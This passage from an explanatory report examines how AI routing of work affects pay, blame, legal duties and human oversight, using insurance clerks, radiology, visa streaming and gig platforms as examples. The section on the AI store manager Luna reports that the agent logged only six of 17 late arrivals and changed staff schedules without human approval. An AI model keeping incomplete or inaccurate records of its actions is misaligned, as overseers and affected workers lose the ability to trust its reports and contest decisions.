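Allocation can also make an existing target harmful. Suppose three quarters of the insurer's claims take a clerk 40 minutes each and the rest take two hours. The average is one hour, so a target of 40 claims in a 40-hour week is reasonable. If a router then sends the short claims to the model and the long ones to clerks, meeting the target would take 80 hours. A clerk paid by the claim would lose half her income while working just as hard. She would probably blame the router, but the insurer could fix the problem by changing the target or the pay.

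### Why acceptance is a poor test

The experiment by Dong and colleagues shows how workers can accept a worse deal. They recruited 382 players of the computer game Minecraft, who each played three ten-minute rounds, trying to make an iron pickaxe. After each round, a manager rated the player as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, which earned them nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents. The manager was either a human or an AI that followed rules based on human principles for judging progress.

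Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round, and an AI manager paid 18, about 40 percent less. Yet players under the AI did not rate their treatment as less fair, and their motivation did not reliably decline. Players tended to feel unfairly treated when a human manager rated their skill lower than they did themselves, but this reaction was weaker under the AI. Dong and colleagues suggest that people take less offense at an impersonal system. But under a second AI, which was trained on people's ratings of gameplay videos and paid only 11 cents a round, both perceived fairness and motivation fell.

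The result for motivation is less certain than the paper's title implies. The estimate for the first AI was slightly negative, and its margin of error includes a drop larger than the one measured under the second AI. Players couldn't talk to one another, so they had little chance of finding out that others were earning more. Since everyone had the same task, the experiment shows how people react when an AI judges and pays them, which may differ from how they react when it allocates their work.

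Dong and colleagues warn of "silent exploitation," in which workers don't protest because the system seems impartial. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses workers' acceptance to justify machine allocation. The Alibaba pickers are a milder example. They earned an hourly wage, so the company got about 16 percent more work for the same pay. They may well have been happier, but that alone doesn't show that the arrangement was good for them.

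Cheon and Erickson describe another way workers can cooperate with a system that doesn't serve their interests. They draw on the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in a factory where people turned beating their quotas into a game. The game made tedious work more bearable, but it also increased output for the employer. A high satisfaction score in such a workplace could partly reflect how well people had adapted to a bad job.

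People can also reject arrangements that would help them, as Gombolay's participants might have done if the researchers had only asked them to imagine a robot in charge. An insurer still needs to know whether its clerks accept the router, because clerks who hate it may leave or find ways around it. But it should also compare their pay, hours, stress and injuries before and after the change. Acceptance counts for more when clerks know how the router works and what the alternative would be, and can object without risking their jobs. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan similarly caution that finding no difference between human and AI managers in their experiment doesn't justify hiding an AI manager from workers.

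### What a field study should vary

A decisive study would need to separate the allocator, the label and the management practices that often accompany machine allocation. An insurer with many branches could randomly vary three things among them:

- A supervisor or a router decides which clerk gets each claim.
- The clerks receive their lists from the supervisor or from the router's screen, whichever of them made the decision.
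- The clerks have individual productivity targets, or they don't.

This gives eight combinations. To avoid deceiving anyone, the insurer would tell all clerks at the start that the label on a list might name the wrong source. That would weaken the label's effect, but the insurer would also learn whether the label still matters to people who know it may be wrong.

The researchers should ask clerks beforehand how they expect to feel under each arrangement, then ask them how they feel after a month and after a year. This would directly test whether people overestimate how much they will dislike AI allocation. When measuring output, the researchers should count errors and complaints as well as claims, and allow for how long each kind of claim takes. They should also record pay, overtime, sick leave and resignations, because satisfaction scores can miss harm that people have adapted to.

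If output varied among branches by about 10 percent for other reasons, the insurer would need roughly 125 branches to detect a 5 percent effect from any one of the three changes. It would need about 500 to detect a 5-point difference between the router's effects with and without targets. That second comparison is the most useful for deciding what to change. If the router made clerks worse off only where they had targets, the insurer could keep the router and drop the targets. If it made them worse off everywhere, the insurer could try letting them choose among the claims the router sends.

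## Who is blamed when an AI chose which person handled the case

When an AI assigns an insurer's claims to clerks, the clerks still sign the letters. If the insurer wrongly refuses a claim, the customer will probably blame the clerk who signed the refusal, even though she may have had no say in whether she got the claim, how long she had for it or whether a colleague would check her work.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named the general problem of people being blamed for the failures of automated systems they have little control over. The blame they absorb protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

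### Elish's accidents

In 1979, part of the reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted after operators shut off emergency cooling pumps that had started automatically. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away. No gauge showed the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble but had kept the reactor running. Two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming it primarily on human error.

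In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the flight computer handed control to two junior pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automation. One pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus had recognized the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, but this plane still had the old ones. American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish notes that the certification rules count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under those rules, only the pilot can be blamed if the handover fails.

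The operators in these accidents did make mistakes, which Elish does not deny, but she objects that the public blamed them alone. She also describes a counterexample, the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine. Its software led technicians to give massive overdoses because the screen indicated that the machine had not delivered the dose, so they gave it again. The press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and months of inquiry had traced it to the manufacturer before the story became public. Elish infers that operators are most at risk of unfair blame right after a widely reported accident. A few well-known accidents can't show how often operators are unfairly blamed.

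### What changes when a machine allocates the work

The operators Elish describes shared control of a single task with a machine. A clerk who receives a claim from a router may have full control over the decision on that claim. But she doesn't control the router's earlier choices to send her the claim, give her ten minutes for it, and not have a second clerk look at it. An investigator would find that a qualified person had all the documents and got the answer wrong.

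Staff also take the blame when a human supervisor distributes work badly, so the problem is not entirely new. But a clerk can tell a supervisor that she isn't ready for a truck accident case, and an investigator can ask the supervisor why she got it anyway. With a router, the clerk can object and the investigator can get an explanation only if someone has set up a way for them to do so.

### One claim and three errors

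Suppose a truck hits a self-employed courier's van, and the insurer wrongly refuses her claim because a clerk misread a clause about commercial use. She loses three months' income. Four parties could share the responsibility: the clerk, the head of claims who set the routing policy, the insurer that employs them both, and the developer that sold the software.

The router might have kept the claim when it should have passed it to a clerk. The model's confidence was 90 percent, above the 80 percent threshold, so it decided the claim itself and refused it. No clerk saw the claim, so none can be blamed. If the model is right on only 70 percent of such claims, the developer sold a badly calibrated product or the insurer failed to check it. But if the 90 percent is accurate, the routing policy allows about ten wrong decisions in every 100 claims like this one. The head of claims should answer for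 accepting that rate, and the insurer for employing too few clerks to lower it. The insurer also owes the courier a way to have a person reconsider her claim.

Customers and workers may try to hold the developer responsible too. *From Hire to Fire*, an article on employers' liability, describes *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a job applicant sued the developer of the screening software after more than 100 rejections. He alleged discrimination by race, age and disability, and the court let the claim proceed as a nationwide collective action. The ruling did not find the developer liable, but it let the case go ahead even though the developer sold the software rather than using it.

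Alternatively, the router might have sent the claim to a clerk who had never handled a truck accident, because she had the fewest open claims, although a colleague who knew trucks was free. She should answer for misreading a clause that any clerk ought to understand, and for keeping quiet if she knew she lacked the experience and could have said so. The head of claims should answer for the mismatch if the policy ignored experience, and the developer should if the policy included experience but the software failed to apply it. Blame for bad matches can also build up over time. Peru's algorithm gave complex cases to novices and veterans alike, so a novice with several complex cases could have looked slow.

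Blame is hardest to assign when a misleading label contributed to the error. Here the router sent the claim to an experienced clerk, marked it "low risk", allowed ten minutes instead of an hour and assigned nobody to check the result. The label was in effect an instruction about how carefully to look. Similarly, radiologists in MASAI who saw a low score had reason to think cancer was unlikely, and they had no second reader.

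Suppose 10 of every 1,000 low-risk claims contain a detail that should change the decision. If clerks would catch nine of them with an hour per claim but only six with ten minutes, the time limit raises the number of errors from one to four. Nobody can tell which three errors the limit caused, because each file shows only that a clerk overlooked something. The policy may still be sensible, since it saves more than 800 hours of work and adds three errors. In that case, the insurer gains the hours and should also bear the cost of the errors. The clerk should answer only for what a careful person would notice in ten minutes.

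### What mock jurors think

In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how an AI's output affects blame. According to AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The five versions differed in whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the abnormality.

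When the AI had flagged the brain bleed that the radiologist missed, 72.9 percent held the radiologist liable, compared with 50.0 percent when the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7 and 63.5 percent. Some of this difference is reasonable, since a radiologist who sees a flag has a reason to look again. But when people knew that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for missing a flagged brain bleed fell to 48.8 percent. Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something an AI found could be worse for radiologists than missing it with no AI.

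*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up study with 282 participants, varied whether the radiologist had reviewed the scan once or twice before making the same error. Nearly 75 percent of participants thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after one review, compared with 53 percent after two. Penn State notes that the study did not explore why, but participants probably took the second review as a sign of diligence. In a routed workflow, the routing software may determine whether there is time for a second review, so a radiologist could look careless because of the software's choice.

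The AI did not choose who read the scan in either experiment. The version most like a misleading "low risk" label is the one in which the AI also missed the abnormality, and at least half of the participants still blamed the radiologist. This suggests that a wrong label would only partly protect the clerk from blame.

A direct test would describe the same missed cancer to every participant but vary whether a supervisor or an AI had assigned the case to a single reader, and whether that reader could have asked for a second reader. Participants would divide the blame among the reader, the manager, the hospital and the developer. If they could judge only the reader, the experiment itself would focus blame on the person closest to the error. Detecting a fall from 60 to 50 percent in the share who hold the reader liable would take about 385 people for each of the four versions, or about 1,540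 in total.

### The visa streaming tool

Britain's Home Office used an algorithm for years to sort visa applications by how much scrutiny they should receive. This "streaming tool" rated applicants green, yellow or red, and the rating influenced how officials treated them, according to EPIC's *UK Government Agrees to Stop Using ‘Visa Streaming’ Algorithm* (2020). The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, represented by the legal group Foxglove, challenged the tool in court.

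According to Monckton Chambers (2020), whose barristers acted for the council, it argued that the tool's use of nationality was racial discrimination, that the tool encouraged officials to look for reasons to confirm its rating, and that the tool created a feedback loop. Suppose officials refuse 10 percent of applicants after a quick check and 20 percent after a thorough one, whatever their nationality. A nationality that starts on the red list will then have twice the refusal rate of the others, which will seem to justify keeping it there.

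The government's lawyers wrote on August 3, 2020 that the government would stop using the tool, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). It stopped on August 7 and promised a redesign by the end of October that would consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality (Computer Weekly, 2020). Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* notes that the government made this decision before the court could hear the case, so no judge ruled on the arguments.

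The challenge targeted the department that owned the tool, not the officials who had refused the visas. As with the Therac-25, the complaint was about a system fault that affected many people, rather than one dramatic error. An applicant who contested a single refusal might have seen only an official's decision. To show that the red rating had contributed, the applicant would have needed a record of the rating and how it had changed the official's work.

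### The AI store manager

In a case from August 2026, by contrast, headlines credited an AI with more responsibility than it had. Andon Labs, an AI research startup, had put an agent called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco and given it a budget of $100,000 and the job of hiring staff. Luna runs on a version of Anthropic's Claude, though reports differ on which one. In a blog post on August 14, Andon Labs described what it believed was the first time an AI boss had fired a human employee. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes the company as admitting that "we had to remind her to act."

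The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a handbook that required a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days and allowed dismissal for repeated lateness, but it had lost track of these rules. Someone at Andon Labs told it to search its memory for them and consider whether the employee was the right fit. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that Luna first recommended a formal warning and agreed to dismissal only after further prompting. People at Andon Labs, the legal employer, then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*.

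TIME's headline for Perrigo (2026), *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, attributes the dismissal to the AI. But Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, thought that people seemed to have led the agent, Luna, to the decision. This is the reverse of a moral crumple zone, because the machine is blamed for something people did. Andon Labs disclosed its prompting, but a less open employer could keep prompting an agent until it recommended an unpopular dismissal and then present the decision as the agent's.

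Luna also managed the shifts. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, lists changes to employees' schedules among the decisions that no human approved first. TechFeed, summarizing a report in The Decoder, says the employee once opened the shop 68 minutes late while working a shift alone. The employee was responsible for being late, but not for the schedule, which had nobody else there to open the shop.

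According to the same summary, Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. Anyone relying on its log would have thought the employee was late for about a quarter of the shifts instead of three quarters. The missing entries made the employee look better, but the log could as easily have left out an excuse for the lateness.

### When a log makes responsibility clearer

Even so, a good log could show who was responsible more clearly than most offices can now. When a supervisor hands out claims by habit, nobody may be able to find out later why the courier's claim went to a novice. A router can record its confidence, the threshold, which clerks were free, how much time it allowed and whether a second check was available. With that record, an investigator could easily tell apart the three errors that might have cost the courier her income.

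De Stefano (2025) is less optimistic and argues that algorithmic systems build managers' powers into automated processes that are difficult to scrutinize or contest. A log's usefulness depends on what it contains and who can see it. It should record the reasons for the routing and the alternatives the router rejected when the choice is made, because an explanation that an agent writes afterwards may not match what happened. Clerks and customers who dispute a decision need access to the log. Somebody also has to check it against other evidence, as Luna's six entries show. A record of outcomes alone is not enough, since the visa tool's refusal rates would have appeared to confirm its ratings.

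The clerk also needs the right to send a case back, or to ask for more time or a second opinion. ClueBot, a program that undoes vandalism on Wikipedia, is a partial precedent. Wikipedia's human editors objected to some of the bot's decisions, and its developers responded by refining its rules, limiting its authority and creating formal ways to challenge it, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2026). The precedent is only partial because the editors were contesting the bot's judgment of their work rather than refusing work it had assigned.

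A right to return claims would make clerks' position worse if using it put them behind on their targets. A clerk would then keep a claim she wanted to return, and the insurer could argue that she had accepted it. The certification rule for autopilots had the same flaw, because it counted the time a pilot had to take over whether or not the pilot could use it. Clerks must therefore not be penalized for returning a claim, and a colleague must have time to take it. This need not take up much of the office's time. If clerks read 10 of their 200 weekly claims for 15 minutes each before returning them, the office loses two and a half hours. Some clerks might return every difficult claim, so a supervisor should review the returns. The returns would also show where the router misjudges what clerks can do.

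Finally, the routing policy needs a named owner with the power to change the threshold, the time limits and the rules for second checks. Without that power, the head of claims could become the next moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a policy that the budget determined. If the head of claims asks for three more clerks so that the model can pass more doubtful claims to people, and the insurer refuses, the log should record both the request and the refusal. Whoever refused would then be responsible for the additional errors.

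## What the law requires when a machine allocates work

The insurer's router determines what the clerks work on and which claimants have a person look at their claims. This raises two legal questions. The first is whether a machine may assign people their work, and the second is whether human oversight means anything if a machine chooses which cases the humans see. European law fairly clearly allows a machine to assign work under certain conditions, but the second question is still open.

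### When task allocation is high-risk

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets its strictest requirements for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Point 4 of its Annex III, which covers employment, includes systems intended "to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics." These systems are legal, but the developer must manage their risks, build in logging and design them so that people can oversee them. The employer must assign competent people to oversee them, keep the logs, and tell workers and their representatives before using the system.

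These duties do not apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the EU published an amending regulation on July 24, 2026. According to the National Law Review, the regulation moved the starting date for Annex III systems, including those used in employment, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027.

Whether the insurer's router is high-risk depends on the information it uses. A router that only chooses between the model and the clerks as a group, based on the clerks' average accuracy, probably falls outside point 4, as does one that assigns claims at random, like Peru's algorithm. A router that predicts each clerk's accuracy from past results almost certainly falls inside it. The strictest duties therefore apply to matching cases with individual workers, and an insurer could avoid them by choosing a cruder router, even if it produced more errors.

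The distinction still makes sense, because a system that uses people's records can also punish them for what is in those records. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a 2020 ruling against the delivery company Deliveroo. A court in Bologna found that the company's system unlawfully cut workers' access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they had been sick or on strike.

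### Uber, Ola and the Italian teachers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to machine allocation. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

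Drivers from London tested this in the Netherlands against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber's "batched matching" system groups nearby drivers and passengers and finds the best pairings within the group, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. In 2021, the district court held that the drivers had not adequately explained why this matching had a legal or significant effect on them (EU Law Analysis, 2021). The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on April 4, 2023. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists assigning rides, calculating prices and rating drivers among the processes that the appeal court treated as automated decisions.

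The drivers had asked for information, so the court did not have to decide whether the companies could keep allocating rides this way. It ordered the companies to explain their systems. Metikoš (2023) notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the explanation had to cover the factors behind the decisions and their relative weight, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. The companies argued that this would expose trade secrets, but the court found that the risk did not justify withholding everything.

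The court also limited the right to an explanation to decisions that software makes alone. Metikoš criticizes this limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. Austria's data protection authority had granted an explanation in such a case in 2020. But a company can't avoid Article 22 by adding a reviewer in name only. Uber said that staff in Kraków had reviewed its decisions to deactivate drivers suspected of fraud, but the court found that their involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act." The translation is by Fountain Court Chambers, one of whose barristers had advised the drivers' lawyer.

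In a collective action, Stichting WIE International is asking a Dutch court to rule on the allocation itself. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the foundation's summary of its claim, argues that Uber's automated ride allocation and pay-setting both violate Article 22 and that no exception applies. The foundation cites a preliminary estimate that 48 percent of the Dutch drivers in its data came to earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. This estimate is the claimant's evidence, and it combines the effects of allocation and pay-setting. If the court considered the two separately, the foundation would need to show how much drivers lose from allocation alone.

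Regulators have so far punished a more drastic kind of decision than allocating work. In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber about €825 million for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically. The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, stresses in *Automated decisions* (2026) that no human intervened at all and that drivers lost income. Uber said it would appeal (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). A driver whose account is blocked gets no rides at all, whereas one who loses a ride to a colleague may get another a minute later. A significant effect is harder to show from one allocation than from hundreds that follow the same pattern.

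Italian courts have been stricter when the state is the employer. Biber describes an algorithm that assigned teachers to schools and sent thousands to the wrong posts. It required some teachers with autistic children to move from Calabria, in the far south, to Prato in Tuscany. In April 2019, Italy's highest administrative court held that authorities could use such procedures only if people could fully understand the rule behind them, though it did not require them to release the code. That September, a lower court in Rome went further and held that software may assist officials but never replace their judgment, even if the software is perfect. The second ruling is close to Amodei's argument about self-determination, since neither depends on how accurate the software is.

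### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gives stronger rights to the roughly 43 million people in the EU who work through apps. It covers software that takes or supports significant decisions about them, explicitly including decisions about access to work assignments. Because of the word "supports", workers keep these rights even when a person makes the final decision, which would close the gap that Metikoš criticizes.

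Platforms must tell workers which automated systems they use and which factors matter most. Workers can get an explanation of a decision and ask for a review, and the platform must answer within two weeks. Platforms must assess how these systems affect working conditions at least every two years, and the staff who do so must have the authority to override decisions. Only a human may suspend or dismiss a worker. Software may still assign rides and deliveries, but an answer about a lost delivery would come too late for the courier to make it, so compensation would be the only useful remedy.

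Only four EU countries (Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia) met the December 2, 2026 deadline for putting these rules into national law, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Simet and Bacciarelli, who draw on Human Rights Watch research and want faster action, counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions fear some governments will weaken existing labor law when they implement the directive.

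The delay matters because a directive generally binds private companies only through national law. A courier in Berlin can use the GDPR against a platform today, but can't yet sue it for breaking the directive. The directive won't help the insurer's clerks in any case, because it covers only work done through digital platforms. They have to rely on the GDPR and, from the end of 2027, the AI Act.

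### The United States

The United States has no comparable federal law on machines allocating work. Ordinary employment law still applies, so an employer whose software gave the worst shifts to older workers could face a discrimination claim. Since January 2026, Illinois has explicitly barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in decisions about hiring, promotion or the terms of employment. Employers there must also tell workers when they use AI for such decisions.

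California's legislature passed a broader bill in 2025, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have required employers to notify workers about automated systems and barred them from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that its notification rules would cover even innocuous tools. The bill's sponsor introduced a new version in 2026.

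California's privacy regulations, which the state approved in September 2025, list the assignment of work among the significant decisions for which a business must give notice and explain its use of automation, starting on January 1, 2027. They cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. People can normally opt out of such automated decisions, but an employer may refuse if it uses the system only to assign work or set pay, and the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A clerk in Sacramento could therefore learn how the router works, but would probably still have to take the claims it assigns.

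### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be aware of the tendency to trust it too much. They must be able to stop the system, and to decide "in any particular situation" not to use it or to override it. Developers have to provide for these abilities only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Like the other duties, Article 14 will apply to Annex III systems from December 2027.

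The article would not protect the insurer's car-insurance customers, because Annex III covers AI that assesses risks or sets prices for life and health insurance, but not AI that settles car-damage claims. So the router could be high-risk because of how it assigns work to the clerks, even though the model that refuses customers' claims is not.

Public benefits are on the list. Suppose an agency's model decides 900 of every 1,000 applications and passes the other 100 to officials, who can override the model on those. They could override one of the 900 decisions only if they could open any file and had some reason to pick that one.

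The agency could argue that this is enough. Article 14 concerns oversight of a system, and an agency can oversee a system by auditing samples, watching error rates and keeping the power to switch it off. The article explicitly requires people to check each output in only one case. When someone uses AI to identify a person from biometric data such as a face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

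An applicant could answer that an official cannot really override the model "in any particular situation" if the model selects which situations the official hears about. The agency's reading seems closer to the text, but it makes the audits essential, because an agency that never checked the 900 could not notice if the model behaved unexpectedly on them.

### Rules that fix the human share

Some laws avoid this problem by specifying in advance what people must do. One example is the two-person rule for biometric matches. Another is Germany's breast screening rules, which during the PRAIM study required two doctors to read every mammogram independently. The AI could tag an examination as normal, but it could not replace either doctor. In Sweden's MASAI trial, most examinations had only one reader, based on the AI's score.

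California has a comparable rule for health insurance. Since January 2025, only a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers may still let software approve care. The rule thus requires a person to make the decisions where an error does the most harm to the patient, but not to review every request.

A patient or an inspector can check such a rule easily, because they only need to know whether a doctor made the determination, not whether a threshold was sensible or a confidence score accurate. But the human share of the work stays the same when the evidence changes. If MASAI's results hold up elsewhere, a law that requires two human readers for every woman would use about 44 percent of the reading time for little or no benefit. A fixed share also guarantees only that a person is present, so a doctor who confirms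 60 denials an hour on a computer's recommendation satisfies the wording of such a rule about as well as one who reads the files.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks most oversight rules have this weakness. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some require that officials be free to depart from the software's advice, and some require human involvement to be meaningful.

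Green cites studies showing that people working with algorithms defer to bad advice, override good advice, and often make the results less accurate or less fair. Warning them of the danger or explaining the algorithm doesn't reliably help. Green argues that if governments require human oversight anyway, the presence of a person makes a flawed system look safe, so an agency can adopt software that it could not otherwise have justified. When the software fails, the agency and the developer can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error, making that official Elish's moral crumple zone.

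Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency that wants to use an algorithm. Before adopting one, the agency would have to show that the decision is suitable for an algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's justification and could reject it.

The main reply is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several others, including keeping things running when the system fails, giving reasons, treating someone with dignity, taking responsibility and slowing the process down. An official who is no more accurate than the software might still do some of these things well. But Crootof and colleagues share much of Green's skepticism. They want lawmakers to state which role the person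 has and to regulate the person and the machine together, so that the person has the time, training and authority for that role.

The experiments on routing suggest another reply, that people's value as overseers depends on which cases they see. People beat GPT-4o at fact-checking only where it was unsure, and an alert in PRAIM led radiologists to cancers they would otherwise have missed. Green's evidence is stronger against asking people to watch everything than against giving them a well-chosen tenth of the cases. But if good oversight depends on good routing, the law has to address the routing too.

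### Is routing a decision?

The most important precedent concerns credit scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the score to banks. A woman who had been refused credit wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at her score. SCHUFA argued that the bank makes the decision. In his March 2023 opinion, Advocate General Pikamäe advised the EU's Court of Justice that a score can largely predetermine the bank's choice. He also warned, as Biber explains, that a narrow reading of Article 22 would leave a gap in people's protection. The court agreed in December 2023, ruling that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

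The judgment would cover some routing. For example, if the insurer's clerks almost always follow the router's "low risk" label, the router has in effect decided those claims, even though a clerk signs the letters. The insurer's records could show how often clerks depart from the label and whether they do so less when they have less time.

When the model keeps a claim and refuses it, the refusal is itself an automated decision, so the customer can rely on Article 22 without arguing about the routing. Cases are more difficult when the machine keeps them and nothing seems to happen. Under the Córdoba trial's AI strategy, no radiologist would read the 70 percent of mammograms that the AI rated safest. A woman whose cancer the AI missed would receive the usual reassuring letter and have no refusal to contest. She might never learn that there had been a choice about whether a doctor would read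 her mammogram.

The argument for treating routing as a decision follows from SCHUFA. Early stages of a process can affect a person, as the final one can, and the law would leave a gap if no one had to answer for the stage that mattered most. Routing also determines whether anyone will hear facts missing from the data, such as that someone has found a lump or is about to lose their home.

On the other hand, routing by itself changes nobody's rights. Organizations sort their work all the time, and if every sorting step were a decision under Article 22, a hospital might need a legal basis for the order of its waiting list. The effect on one person may also be tiny. In the earlier example of 1,000 low-risk claims, the shorter time limit added three errors, which raised each customer's risk by 0.3 percentage points. That increase is hard to call significant for any one customer, although the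 errors are serious for the three who lost money.

Recent cases have not settled whether routing is a decision, but they have made the question more important. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. A customer could therefore ask why a model refused her claim, but she could ask why no person read it only if routing is a decision. The Dutch fine against Uber concerned deactivations that had no human involvement at any stage, so the regulator did not have to consider a system that involves people in only some cases.

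A court or regulator would therefore have to decide whether withholding a case from human attention is an automated decision under Article 22 if a person might well have reached a different result. The insurer could test whether people would reach different results by taking 2,000 similar claims that the model would normally keep and sending a randomly chosen half to clerks, who would need five weeks for them. If the model refused 12 percent of its half and the clerks refused 8 percent of theirs, about 40 of every 1,000 customers would lose their payment because of the routing. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. If both refused about 10 percent, the insurer would have a good argument that its routing affects nobody significantly, provided the clerks and the model were also refusing the same kinds of claim.

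Even if the answer favored the customers, the insurer could keep routing claims by machine under one of the exceptions. It would have to tell customers that no person had read their claims and let them ask for a person to do so. If a tenth of the 800 customers whose claims the model settles each week asked, two of the five clerks would spend all their time on those requests.

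## Skill and overview when people see only the cases a machine sends them

A customer who asks for a person to read her claim relies on the clerks knowing how to judge an ordinary one, but after a few years of routing they may not. If the model handles the cracked windshields and simple dents, new clerks can't learn on those claims and experienced clerks get no practice on them. Besides this skill, clerks can lose their overview, which is their working picture of all the claims, including those they don't handle. Even a clerk who kept all her skill might not notice that the model had begun paying a new kind of fraudulent claim, because she would never see those claims.

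### Operators out of the loop

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described both losses among operators of automated industrial plants. Designers automated whatever they could and left operators an arbitrary set of remaining tasks, mainly watching the system and taking over when it failed. But skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth. An operator who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner, and will have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual.

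Bainbridge thought classroom teaching could not replace this experience, because people learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. She reported a concern that the first automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have the same skills. An insurer in its first years of routing claims by machine would likewise be relying on clerks who had learned on every kind of claim, so good early results would be weak evidence of how well their successors would do.

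Bainbridge treated knowledge of the current situation as a separate problem from skill. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly had to take over an automated plant had no such preparation, however skilled they were.

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people carry out a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions, and varied how much control they had over the result. When the system failed, people who had been less aware of the situation took longer to decide by themselves. How much awareness they lost depended largely on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was that people had shifted from working out decisions themselves to passively taking in the system's.

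*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) compared ten ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer. Thirty students had to eliminate colored boxes before they reached the center of a screen. The students handled the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped carry it out, and fewer when the computer also helped with the strategy. This suggests that people can give up much of the execution without harm if they keep the planning.

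These experiments used short laboratory tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning, who have studied process control in realistic simulators for twenty years, report that models from this field have been of little use in predicting performance in those simulators. The experiments also differ from routing because participants could at least watch the system handle the whole task, whereas clerks would work actively on the claims they received and see none of the others.

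### What studies of AI assistance show about skill

The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centers used the software on some days and not on others. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4 percent of the later ones. The margin of error for this 6-point drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

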